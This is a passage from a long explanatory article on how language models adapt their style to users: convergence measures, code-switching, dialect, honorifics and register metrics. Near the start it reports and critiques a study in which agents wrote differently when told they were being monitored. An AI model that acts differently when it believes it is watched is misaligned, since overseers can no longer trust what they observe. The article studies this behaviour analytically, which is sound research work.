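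The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, so its ratio is 0.83. The researchers recorded how much the ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

| What the system prompt told the agents | Average rise in ratio | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
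| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are under monitoring and evaluation (no university named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is monitoring you, with no humans present | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

These results don't fully support the paper's title. The conditions differed overall (p = 0.031), but after correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between monitoring by university researchers and having them as a passive audience. That difference was large (Cohen's d = 1.05). The comparison in the title, between watched and unwatched agents, was not significant. The published averages and spreads give an effect size of about 0.65 for monitoring by researchers against no monitoring, which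 could be a real effect that 20 sessions per condition were too few to establish. The difference between human and AI observers was smaller, at about 0.36.

A replication produced puzzling figures. In three of the four conditions it repeated, its average matched the original to a tenth of a percentage point. Averages of 20 sessions that vary this much would normally differ by a point or two.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read the results as support for Bell's account, treating the researchers who evaluate the debate as its addressees. But the agents were debating one another, which would make the researchers auditors or overhearers. Labov's account fits the higher figures under monitoring about equally well, since he expected speech to become more careful whenever somebody records it.

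Message length may also have distorted the measure. Longer texts repeat more words, so their type-token ratio tends to be lower, and the passive-audience condition had both the longest messages and the smallest rise in the ratio. But the difference in average length is too small to explain the smaller rise by itself. If the number of different words grows roughly as the 0.7 power of length, which is plausible for short texts, messages 3% longer would have a ratio only about 1% lower. Average length also doesn't explain the gap between watched and unwatched agents, because the unwatched agents wrote the shortest messages, which should have raised their ratio.

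A change in message length during the debate could have a much larger effect. On the same assumption, messages half as long in the last round as in the first would raise the ratio by about 23%, close to the rises in the table. Individual messages did vary that much. For example, one quoted from the seventh round of an unmonitored debate has only 431 characters. The paper gives average length only for whole sessions, so its figures can't rule this out. Comparing equal numbers of words from the first and last rounds would remove the problem.

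## Accommodation: how far a model moves toward its user's style

A user's messages are evidence of who is reading and a sample of how that person writes. A model can move toward that style or away from it. If a user types "boiler's banging again, shld i turn it off?", the reply could begin "Yeah, turn it off for now", "Yes, turn the boiler off for now" or "It is advisable to discontinue use of the appliance."

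The social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop a theory of such choices in the 1970s. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) traces the theory back to its origins as speech accommodation theory. In the theory's terms, the first reply converges toward the user's style, the second is maintenance if the chatbot writes to everybody that way, and the third diverges from the user's style.

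Giles, Coupland and Coupland, in *Communication, context, and consequence*, attribute convergence mainly to an often unconscious wish for approval or belonging. People therefore tend to converge more toward those who have power over them. In a role-play study set in a bilingual workplace in Quebec, foremen adopted managers' language more than workers'. In Taiwan, salespeople converged toward customers more than customers did toward them. Upward convergence is a shift toward a more prestigious variety, and downward convergence is a shift toward a less prestigious one. Downward convergence can also be a way to seek approval, as when a politician picks up the local accent at a market.

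Divergence can express a group identity. In one experiment, people learning Welsh answered questions from a man with a very English accent. After he called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future", their Welsh accents broadened, and one woman quietly conjugated a rude Welsh verb into the microphone.

People also converge toward how they expect someone to speak, which may differ from how that person actually speaks. Giles and colleagues describe pairs of low-status and high-status speakers who sounded alike at first and then moved apart, because each shifted toward the accent and speed they associated with the other's status.

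### Echoing what one has just heard

In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004), Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed a rival account that needs no social motive. Hearing a word or construction makes it easier to produce, an effect called priming, so as two people talk, they come to talk alike largely automatically. When researchers phoned shopkeepers and asked "At what time does your shop close?", the shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "Five o'clock". In *The interactive-alignment model*, Pickering and Garrod defended their view that modelling the other person plays only a minimal part.

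In *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011) tested whether convergence requires a motive, using about 220,000 exchanges from film scripts. The characters might gain approval from each other, but the scriptwriter gains none from either. The characters still converged on all nine classes of function words (grammatical words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions), although less than people on Twitter did. A scriptwriter inventing a plausible next line does something close to what a language model does.

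Priming alone doesn't explain all of people's accommodation, as *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004) argued. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) reports that in three-way conversations, the people a speaker addressed went on to reuse that speaker's constructions more than the people who only listened. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people echoed the same speaker's sentence structures less when they believed the speaker was artificial.

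Priming predicts that a language model's reply will most resemble the latest text, whoever wrote it, so a user who pastes in a solicitor's letter should get an answer in slightly legal language. Accommodation theory predicts that the reply will also depend on who the user seems to be. The model should converge more toward users of high status, and sometimes toward a stereotype of how a user talks. A model presumably has no need for approval, but post-training on raters' preferences could have a similar effect, and a model might also reproduce the deference in the human conversations it learned from. An experimenter could separate the two accounts by keeping the user's message the same and changing only whether the system prompt describes the user as a judge or an apprentice. Priming by the message couldn't explain a difference between the replies, though the description itself might prime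 the model a little.

### Two measures of convergence

The style-matching score compares two texts on one feature. If a is the amount in one text and b the amount in the other, the score is

1 − |a − b|/(a + b)

and runs from 0 to 1. If a user writes 10 words and the model replies with 30, the score for length is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. If pronouns make up 8% of the message and 12% of the reply, the score for pronouns is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

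The formula gives the same result if a and b are swapped, so it can't show who moved toward whom. Two people who always write alike score highly even if neither adjusts, so researchers compare the score with that of randomly paired texts. If neither text has the feature, the formula gives zero divided by zero. An analyst who counts this as a perfect match will give high scores to a model that rarely uses the feature.

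Conditional convergence, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used for the films, has a direction. It is

P(reply has the feature | prompt has it) − P(reply has the feature)

where "prompt" means the turn just before the reply. Suppose a user sends 100 messages, of which 40 contain a negative such as "not". The model's reply contains a negative in 28 of those 40 cases and in 22 of the other 60. The first probability is 28/40 = 0.70, the second is 50/100 = 0.50, and the score is 0.20. A score below zero would mean divergence.

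This measure records only whether a feature occurs, so it is sensitive to length. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, studied arguments before the US Supreme Court and discussions among Wikipedia editors. Long turns tend to follow long turns, and a long turn is more likely to contain any given kind of word. When they controlled for reply length, their own measure of lawyers' coordination with judges fell by a factor of about five to seven for articles, auxiliary verbs and impersonal pronouns. Lawyers had also seemed to follow judges much more than judges followed lawyers, as accommodation theory would predict, but most of that difference disappeared under the same control.

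### Models that take over a conversation

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave models the first five turns of an existing conversation and had them take over one speaker's part. The conversations came from film scripts, interviews on the American radio network NPR, and everyday dialogues written by learners of English. The researchers tested eight sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned (post-trained) version. Running these 16 models on all three sets of conversations gave 48 cases. In each case, they compared the model's lines with the original speaker's and with lines drawn at random.

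The models nearly always converged more than random lines did, and often more than the people they replaced. This over-convergence occurred in 62.5% of cases for length and 79.2% for token novelty, the share of words in a reply that are not in the previous turn. In the everyday dialogues, about 76% of the words in people's replies were new. Instruction-tuned models were closer to that figure, at 70% to 76%, than base models, at 66% to 69%.

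Instruction-tuned models generally converged less on the other measures too, except that they repeated more proper nouns. Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretraining causes the convergence, since it rewards text that is consistent with what came before, and many training documents have a single author. This resembles priming more than a wish for approval. On most measures, though, the models' first reply, like the human one, was more similar to the earlier turns of the speaker they were playing than to the other speaker's, so they weren't simply echoing the last line.

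The result for length is much weaker than the result for novelty. The paper's tables give the same 16 length scores, to five decimal places, for the films and the interviews, so at least one set must be wrong. All 16 models outscored people on the interviews, so the interviews account for 16 of the 30 cases of over-convergence on length.

The researchers also cut replies off at 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, whereas radio guests often give long answers to short questions. For a 20-word question, a guest who answers in 100 words scores 1 − 80/120 = 0.33, while a model cut off at 30 words scores 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. The limit alone could make a model seem to over-converge. Base models also matched people's use of quantifiers such as "some" unusually well, but Blevins and colleagues found that this was at least partly because the models seldom used them.

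### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used real conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges between people and ChatGPT. In the sample studied, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are both now several generations old. Blevins took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and measured conditional convergence in both directions, on function words and on the 100 most frequent nouns. The English results are below, with two sets of conversations between people for comparison.

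| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to a user | .068 | .442 |
| A user to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| People in technical support chats | .020 to .022 | .103 to .104 |

Users converged toward ChatGPT about as much as people converge toward each other. ChatGPT converged more toward users, scoring about twice as high as they did for function words and three times as high for nouns, and its score was higher in all eight languages. Negatives account for much of the difference in function words. Without them, the English averages fall to about .050 for ChatGPT and .029 for users.

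The noun scores probably reflect topic more than style. Blevins kept only nouns with a synonym where possible, so that each would represent a choice, but the English list includes "code", "function", "player", "customer" and "market". Somebody who asks for help with code will get a reply that mentions code, whatever the model's style. For the films, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee tested whether topic explained the convergence by comparing each line with one further back in the same conversation. Convergence fell when they skipped a turn, so topic couldn't explain all of it. A stricter test for nouns would count only choices between words for the same thing, such as whether a model writes "bug" or "error" after a user has written "bug".

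Length might explain why ChatGPT scored three times as high as its users. A shared topic doesn't explain the gap by itself, since both were discussing the same thing. An exchange in the English WildChat sample (one message and its reply) averages about 430 tokens, much of it ChatGPT's prose, compared with 28 in the everyday dialogues and 40 in the support chats. A long reply about refunds is very likely to contain the word "refund", while a user's follow-up may be just "how long does it take?"

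An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a noun appears in 3% of users' messages and in 9% of ChatGPT's replies, because the replies are longer. Suppose also that in 1.6% of neighbouring pairs of turns, both turns contain the noun, whoever goes first. ChatGPT's score is then 1.6/3 − 0.09 = 0.44, and the user's is 1.6/9 − 0.03 = 0.15. These are almost exactly the scores in the table, although the association is equally strong in both directions. Whenever that is true, the ratio of the two scores equals the ratio of how often each side uses the word. The paper doesn't give these frequencies, so length may explain all of the threefold difference or only part of it. The same arithmetic applies to function words, where the difference is smaller.

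*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) provides better evidence that models adapt more than users do. The study covered 1,319 long English conversations with GPT-4o, also from WildChat. It compared the rates of ten kinds of function word in neighbouring turns and in turns from unrelated conversations. Similarity specific to the conversation was 1.8 times as large for the model's replies as for the users'. Each comparison, in either direction, paired one user turn with one model turn, so the difference in typical length should matter much less here. Topic may still contribute, because a reply has to address the message before it, while a user can change the subject.

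Chen and colleagues also found that the model adapted most in its first reply, where the similarity was about 2.5 times its average over the next ten. Users adapted gradually, and only in their use of "I" and "you" words. GPT-4o therefore seems to have adjusted its style after a single message and grown no more like the user after that.

### Small adjustments and caricature

A model that repeats a user's words may not write the way the user's community does. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* tested this with 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 transcripts of YouTube videos. The lower-status texts came from communities and videos about poverty, frugality and benefits, and the upper-status texts from those about hobbies such as golf and sailing. Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3 and GPT-5 completed each text from its first 25 words. The researchers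 compared the completions with the originals on 94 features, 67 of them from Biber's work.

The models adjusted their style a little. For example, they used more pronouns and adverbs when they continued lower-status posts, as the original writers had. Telling them to keep the same style, tone and diction made almost no difference. Lengthening the opening from 20 words to 80, tested only with Gemma, also made almost no difference, except that the model came somewhat closer to the upper-status style.

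When the prompt stated the writer's status, the models distinguished the groups more but often exaggerated the differences. All four used shorter words for lower-status writers than those writers used themselves, and longer words for upper-status writers than those writers used. Sometimes the models reversed a real difference. Upper-status posts were shorter on average (about 135 tokens, against 159), but Mistral and Qwen wrote more for upper-status writers and less for lower-status ones. This resembles the speakers who converged toward an accent they only expected to hear. A model can presumably learn such expectations from its training text, which includes a lot of writing about rich and poor people as well as by them.

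The small size of the adjustments is only weak evidence against the models, because the groups themselves wrote quite similarly. Only 31 of the 94 features differed reliably between them on Reddit, and their average Flesch-Kincaid grades were 7.04 and 7.18. The researchers also inferred status from what people posted about, which surely misclassified some people, such as those who post about golf but have little money. The exaggeration is stronger evidence of a fault, since the models went beyond differences that the researchers had measured in the same texts.

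Post-trained models can over-converge on some measures of style yet adapt weakly to a community, barely matching users who write informally or in dialect. This can happen because a reply can reuse a user's nouns and match their number of pronouns while keeping the grammar and formality of a standard assistant.

### When matching helps and when it patronizes

People often respond well to convergence. Giles and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners were more willing to volunteer help when a man asked for it at their own rate of speech. Interviewers have also rated candidates more highly for matching their pace. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) found more style matching in longer Reddit threads, up to a point, but this may be because people who enjoy a discussion both post more and match each other's style more.

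Matching the user's vocabulary is probably the most useful kind of accommodation for a chatbot. If a user calls the router "the white box by the door", the model should probably call it that too, at least until the user has found the right button on it. Users who ask a one-line question usually want a short answer, and those who use technical terms correctly don't need them explained.

Convergence becomes patronizing when it is based on an assumption about what the user can understand. Giles and colleagues cite research on nurses who used baby talk to some elderly people in institutions, regardless of the residents' abilities. Residents who could manage for themselves found it demeaning, but some who were much less able found it comforting. A nurse could tell how a resident would take it only by paying attention to that individual. A model that switches to very simple sentences after a few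 spelling mistakes makes the same error as the nurses, since the user may be an engineer typing on a phone. A user asking what a word means is a much better reason to simplify.

Some features of a message are not worth matching. A user who is learning English may appreciate common words but gains nothing from a reply that copies their mistakes. If someone with a cold asks how to treat "my bacterial infection", a model that repeats the phrase scores well on noun convergence but may encourage them to seek antibiotics they don't need. A user frightened by a banging boiler needs a calm reply.

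Matching can also make a model more persuasive than it should be. Blevins and colleagues warn that users may trust a model more because it matches their style as a person would, even when it is unreliable. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI use, suggests that linguistic alignment may be one mechanism, because it builds rapport, but does not test this. Still, if a user writes in excited capitals about a secret message in the news, a model would probably help more by keeping to its ordinary style.

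## Code-switching, dialects and forms of respect

People also adjust to one another by changing language or dialect, which linguists call code-switching when it happens within a conversation or a sentence. In *Social Meaning in Linguistic Structure* (1972), Jan-Petter Blom and John Gumperz described it in Hemnesberget, a Norwegian village whose residents spoke both a local dialect and the national standard. Teachers there lectured in the standard and changed to the dialect when they wanted open discussion. Blom and Gumperz called this situational switching, because a lecture and a discussion are different situations. At the council office, residents greeted the clerk and asked after the family in dialect, then did their business in the standard. Blom and Gumperz called this metaphorical switching, because the people and the place stayed the same while each variety brought in associations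 from the situations where people normally use it.

The linguist Brit Mæhlum later doubted that the villagers switched so cleanly. She argued that the two separate codes were an idealization, and that the villagers' speech mixed features of both. The two kinds of switching are still worth distinguishing, but not every mixed sentence contains a meaningful switch.

In Carol Myers-Scotton's markedness model, set out in *Social Motivations for Codeswitching* (1993), the meaning of a switch depends on which variety people expect. The expected variety in a familiar setting is the unmarked choice, and it goes with a set of rights and duties between the speakers. By making a marked choice, a speaker proposes a different set. On a Nairobi bus where people normally spoke Swahili to the conductor, one passenger addressed him loudly in his own first language, called him brother and offered him a low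 fare. The others laughed because the passenger was asking a stranger for a discount as if they were related. When people don't know which variety is expected, they may try one and see how the other person responds, which Myers-Scotton calls an exploratory choice.

A language model can switch languages for no reason connected with the conversation, so it helps to check whether the situation explains the switch. Suppose a user asks in Arabic how to silence a phone whose menus are in English. A reply in Arabic that gives the button's name in English is helpful, but a Chinese word in the next sentence is an error. A user who writes in Arabic and gets an answer in English may take it as a comment on their Arabic, even if the switch was an error.

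### Which language to answer in

A question in Arabic calls for a reply in Arabic, unless the user asks for something else. Marchisio and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call failures to do this "language confusion". The whole reply, some of its lines or only stray words can be in the wrong language. Their benchmark covers 15 languages, and they found severe confusion in many of them in Mistral's models and the chat versions of Meta's Llama. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B often changed language between one line and the next, usually to English. Once a reply contains one English line, another becomes more likely.

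The benchmark's main measure is the line-level pass rate, the share of replies in which every line is in the right language according to an automatic language identifier. It is stricter for long replies. If each line had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 90% of ten-line replies would pass, but only 61% of fifty-line replies. Pass rates are therefore comparable only between models that write replies of similar length. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applies the measure to prompts containing four worked examples, which may not be in the requested language, and describes language confusion as arguably more fundamental than task performance. That is surely right for a user who can't read the reply, but a bilingual user may find the confusion only annoying.

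Finer measures do not reliably distinguish errors from useful switches. *TLPO* (2026) counts a word as correct if all its characters belong to the target language's character set. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) also judges each token by its Unicode characters, alongside checks on lines and whole replies. Such tests catch a Chinese word in a Korean reply but miss most English words in a Spanish one. They also penalize an Arabic reply that gives a button's English name. A model trained only to raise this kind of score might learn to translate names the user needs to recognize on the screen.

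### Whether to mix languages

Many bilingual people mix their languages when they write. A user in Delhi might type "yaar flight cancel ho gayi, refund kaise milega?" ("mate, my flight's been cancelled, how do I get a refund?"), which is Hindi in the Latin alphabet with three English words. Myers-Scotton observed that among bilingual friends, mixing is often the unmarked, or expected, choice. Individual switches then have no particular meaning, and only the overall pattern is informative about the speaker. A model therefore shouldn't read anything into the use of English for "refund".

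The model still has to decide how to reply. Formal Hindi in Devanagari script would probably feel stiff, and a Hindi term for "refund" could send the user looking for a button that doesn't exist. An answer entirely in English would be easy to act on but wouldn't match how the user writes. Hindi in the Latin alphabet that keeps the user's English words seems the best choice, and the model can write this way without saying "yaar" back. A character-based test that checked for Devanagari would mark every word of this reply as wrong.

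Reasoning traces, the text that many models write while working through a problem, before answering, are a useful test case because they have no clear audience. The user may never open the trace, a developer or an automated monitor may read it, and training may score only the answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it example solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model's output was hard to read and switched between languages. These switches can't serve to claim rights or duties, because the trace isn't addressed to anybody. If the model reasons just as well with them, they aren't necessarily errors either.

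For its next model, R1, DeepSeek began with supervised fine-tuning on traces that included R1-Zero traces people had filtered and corrected. It then added a language-consistency reward to reinforcement learning, equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test of this reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, traces increasingly mixed languages as training went on. The reward kept them consistent and left mathematics scores comparable, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read. A test on one small model gives little idea of how much the reward would lower scores in larger ones.

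A model may reason better in a language other than the user's. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that forcing reasoning traces into Latin or Chinese characters significantly improved performance on questions written in other scripts. The mixture of languages in a trace mirrored the mixture in the model's internal representations, so the model may be switching to the languages it works best in. The experiment controlled only the script, so it can't show whether English does better than French, for example.

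If nobody reads the reasoning trace, a model answering a question in Hindi might as well reason in English. Once somebody relies on the trace to check how the model reached its answer, the trace has an audience, and a small loss in coding scores could be acceptable. Consistency probably matters more to that reader than which language the model uses, because a trace in one foreign language is easier to translate than one that switches languages mid-sentence.

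### Whether to reply in the user's dialect

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English, taken from sources such as personal letters, Reddit posts and texts. They counted how often ten distinctive features of each variety appeared in the messages and the replies. The replies had 78% as many of these features as the messages for Standard American English and 72% for Standard British English. The figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan and between 2% and 4% for Irish, Scottish, Singaporean, Jamaican and African American English.

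These figures are good evidence that the model answered everyone in standard English, but weaker evidence that it adapted to Americans and Britons. Many of the standard features, such as the "-s" in "that helps", would appear even if the model ignored the user's dialect. In replies to British messages, the share with British spelling fell by about 40 percentage points. The features that survived from the other varieties were mostly words the model had repeated, such as "nyama choma", the Kenyan name for grilled meat.

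Native speakers then rated replies to messages in their own variety. They rated the default replies to the other eight varieties worse than those to the two standard ones: 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% for demeaning content, 15% for condescension and 9% for comprehension. The messages in different varieties came from different kinds of source, so differences in topic could explain some of the gap. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer's style, its replies showed less comprehension and more stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but were 18% worse for stereotyping.

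Both models are now old, but newer chatbots still default to standard English. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to paired prompts that differed in dialect, ignoring any wording copied from the prompt. On its scale, 0 means that the two replies don't differ in dialect, and 1 means that they differ as much as the prompts do. Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for African American English, 0.09 to 0.21 for British spelling and 0.12 to 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin. The comparison is rough because the method of counting differed between varieties. The scores for Pidgin may be higher because the chatbots treat it as a separate language, as many linguists do, and follow the convention of replying in the user's language.

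Models can use more dialect than they do by default. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-2-7B, an open model, used features of African American English at 57% of their natural rate when asked to and at about 1% otherwise. They also trained a small model to match how much dialect a user writes, without adding dialect for people who write standard English.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about whether they want models to use African American English, and had 228 judge text that models had written in it. Participants wanted to decide when a model should use it. They tended to prefer mainstream American English as the default in formal settings, and were more interested in African American English in casual ones. With suitable prompts and examples, the models' text seemed as authentic to them as transcripts of real speech. This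 is compatible with the stereotyping that Fleisig and colleagues found, because their prompt asked only for a match in style and tone, and text can have authentic grammar and still rest on a stereotype.

The argument for matching a user's dialect is that standard English isn't neutral. If a model always replies in standard American English, Americans who write that way get replies in their own variety, while Nigerian and Jamaican users don't, and model output may make up a growing share of what they read. Fleisig and colleagues argue that this difference can reinforce existing discrimination.

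The case for replying in standard English is that most people who write in another variety can also read it, and that a bad imitation of their variety can insult them. Even a good imitation may be unwelcome. On Myers-Scotton's account, African American English from a company's chatbot would be a marked choice, because the chatbot would be addressing the user with the familiarity of a fellow speaker without belonging to the community.

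Letting the user choose agrees best with what Sandoval and colleagues' participants said, but the model still needs a default until the user chooses, and many people will never look for a setting. The evidence seems to support starting in relaxed standard English, not correcting the user's grammar, and changing dialect when the user asks. The model can safely use British spelling unasked for a user who writes "colour", because hardly anyone would feel mocked by it. If the user wants help with a text to a cousin, the model should default to the user's own dialect, since the message goes out under their name.

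### Respect built into grammar

An English speaker can ask either a friend or a judge "Can you send me the file?" A Spanish speaker has to choose between "puedes", "podés" and "puede", the verb forms used with "tú", "vos" and "usted", which all mean "you". Choosing between "tú" and "vos" is mostly a matter of dialect, while choosing "usted" over either is mostly a matter of register. *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries* (2025) explains that Spain also has an informal plural, "vosotros", and a formal one, "ustedes", while Latin America uses "ustedes" for everyone. It recommends "usted" for professional purposes everywhere. That is a sensible default, but "usted" isn't always distant. Close friends in Bogotá often use it with each other.

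Failures are easier to detect where grammar forces a choice, because a checker can look for particular forms. Korean sentences usually end in a form that shows the speaker's relationship to the listener. In *LoCar*, a study of in-car assistants, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) told 11 models which of three styles to use and counted a reply as correct only if every sentence used that style.

| Style | Typical use | Form of "do" | Average accuracy |
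|---|---|---|---|
| Hapsyo | Formal: first meetings, safety alerts | hamnida | 66% |
| Haeyo | Polite everyday conversation | haeyo | 55% |
| Hae | Close friends and family | hae | 87% |

Scores varied widely between models. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, scored 71%, 81% and 99% on the three styles, while Kanana, from the Korean company Kakao, scored 29%, 7% and 77%. The models mostly confused the two polite styles with each other. Models asked to judge the replies made the same mistake and agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when Jeong and colleagues added a simple check on sentence endings.

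A reply passes only if every sentence complies, so the scores may look worse than the replies sounded. If slips are independent, 55% accuracy on five-sentence replies would mean that about one sentence in nine was wrong. Korean speakers also move between hapsyo and haeyo within a conversation, sometimes to sound warmer or more official, so some of these slips might pass unnoticed. But a carmaker that wants one consistent voice has reason to be stricter. The test measures how well a model follows an instruction about style, not whether it could have chosen the style without being told.

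*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested that choice in Bangla, which has three words for "you". "Apni" is for elders, strangers and people in authority, "tumi" is for peers, and "tui" is for close friends, siblings and children. The researchers described scenes from Bangladeshi life and asked 12 models to pick the right pronoun, kinship term or title. Accuracy ranged from 46% for Llama 3 8B to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with about 35% for guessing. For most models, the wrong pronouns were usually too polite, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one or the setting was informal.

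In 157 of the scenes, native speakers had accepted two pronouns. Five of the six models whose probabilities were available put almost all their probability on one. Sijan and colleagues see this as a failure to recognize that people vary. The result is weak evidence for that, because the models were prompted for a single answer and either pronoun counted as correct, so always choosing the same one would not be a mistake.

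Models err in the opposite direction in Javanese. Its levels of respect affect much of the vocabulary, and respect for the listener is partly separate from respect for the person being discussed. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "eats", which is "mangan" in casual Ngoko and "nedha" in formal Krama. A speaker who wants to honour the person eating can say "dhahar" in either style, which produces two further levels, Ngoko Alus and Krama Alus. Sundanese and Madurese, also spoken in Indonesia, have casual and formal vocabularies too, and *LoraxBench* (2025) warns that using the wrong one can seem impolite or awkward.

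GPT-4o correctly identified the Javanese speech level of 53.5% of Farhansyah and colleagues' sentences. It recognized none of those in Ngoko Alus and most often mistook them for Krama Alus, perhaps because the two share honorific words such as "dhahar". A program that looked words up in a dictionary scored 88%. Seven models also wrote short dialogues for 160 pairs of speakers, such as a student and a teacher. They gave the first speaker the right level 41% to 49% of the time and the second 55% to 60%, and providing a guide to the levels didn't reliably help. Farhansyah and colleagues write that the models did better with the first speaker, which contradicts these figures. The discrepancy may arise because the models overused Ngoko, the only level at which they did better with the second speaker. Scenes in which the second speaker was entitled to use Ngoko probably raised that speaker's average.

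Both teams suspect that the training text is the cause. Sijan and colleagues think that models are trained mostly on formal or translated Bangla, and Farhansyah and colleagues found that most collections of Javanese text are skewed toward Ngoko. If they are right, excessive politeness in Bangla isn't a sign of caution, and the same models could be too familiar in another language. The wrong level of politeness would matter more in Javanese, where a student who addressed a teacher in a model's Ngoko would give offence, than in Bangla, where "apni" to a younger cousin might only sound distant.

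In Japanese, too, the right form depends on whether the listener belongs to the speaker's group. An employee tells a colleague that the director is coming with "irasshaimasu", which honours the director, but tells a client with the humble "mairimasu", because the director belongs to the employee's group and the client does not. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 56 pairs of scenes that called for different honorific forms, and compared the probabilities it assigned to two possible continuations. Its preference changed with the scene in 93% of the pairs. This task is easier than the Javanese dialogues, because the model only had to rank forms that Braun had written. The result suggests that even a small model trained on plenty of Japanese can connect the form to the relationship, but whether it can produce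 the right form unprompted needs separate testing.

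## How register failures are measured

Korean sentence endings mark politeness, so Jeong and colleagues could check it with a simple rule. English has few forms that indicate register this clearly, because its registers differ mainly in how often features occur. Researchers therefore either count many features across many texts to see how a model's writing differs from people's, or have a judge rate one reply at a time. The judge is often another language model, so researchers also have to check its ratings.

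### Biber's features and dimensions

In *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), Biber counted 67 grammatical and lexical features, such as contractions, nouns and past-tense verbs, in texts from 23 registers. Some features varied together. For example, texts with many contractions also tended to have many second-person pronouns and few nouns. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, to reduce the counts to six main scales, or dimensions, and named each one after what its features seem to do in a text.

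| Dimension | High-scoring texts | Low-scoring texts | Some features that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, like a chat | Informational, like a report | Contractions, "you", present tense, dropped "that" |
| 2 | Narrative | Not narrative | Past tense, "he", "she" and "they" |
| 3 | Explicit about what they refer to | Dependent on the situation ("here", "yesterday") | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nouns such as "discovery" |
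| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | "Will", "must", "if" clauses |
| 5 | Abstract | Not abstract | Passives, "therefore", "however" |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Planned and compact | That-clauses after verbs, "this" and "these" |

To score a text, an analyst converts the counts to rates, such as contractions per 1,000 words. The analyst then subtracts the average rate for each feature in a reference corpus (a collection of texts) and divides by the standard deviation, so that common features don't outweigh rare ones. The score is the sum of the results for features at the high end of the dimension minus the sum for those at the low end.

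Suppose the reference texts average 15 contractions and 180 nouns per 1,000 words, with standard deviations of 20 and 35. A letter with 35 contractions and 145 nouns per 1,000 words is one standard deviation above average for contractions and one below for nouns. On these two features alone, its score on dimension 1 is 1 − (−1) = 2, so it is fairly involved. Some analysts also weight each feature by its loading, which measures how closely the feature goes with the dimension. Contractions have a loading of 0.90 and nouns −0.80, so the weighted score would be 0.90 × 1 + (−0.80) × (−1) = 1.70.

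Rates are unreliable in short texts because one extra contraction greatly changes the rate in a 20-word text. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, treat about 400 words as the minimum. Most text messages and many emails are much shorter than that.

### Comparing a model's texts with people's

Nieth and colleagues used Biber's features to compare models with people in five registers: recorded conversations, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow instructions, stories by Reddit users, and BBC news. All the human texts date from before the release of ChatGPT. For each text, they wrote a prompt that described the situation without including any of the text. The prompts for conversations gave details such as the speakers' ages, jobs and relationship, where they were, and what they were doing and talking about. The prompts for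 news gave a one-sentence summary and told the model it was writing for a British newspaper.

Nieth and colleagues call this "implicit-register conditioning" because the model has to infer the wording from the situation. But the prompts name the kind of text, so they are a better test of whether a model knows how people write a news report than of whether it can tell that a situation calls for one.

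Seven open models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, each produced 600 texts per register. The researchers cut all the texts, including the human ones, to about 400 words and counted the 67 features in each. The counts place each text at a point in a 67-dimensional space. If a model writes as people do, its 600 points for each register should be distributed like the human ones.

The researchers measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a formula for how similar two texts are:

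k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)

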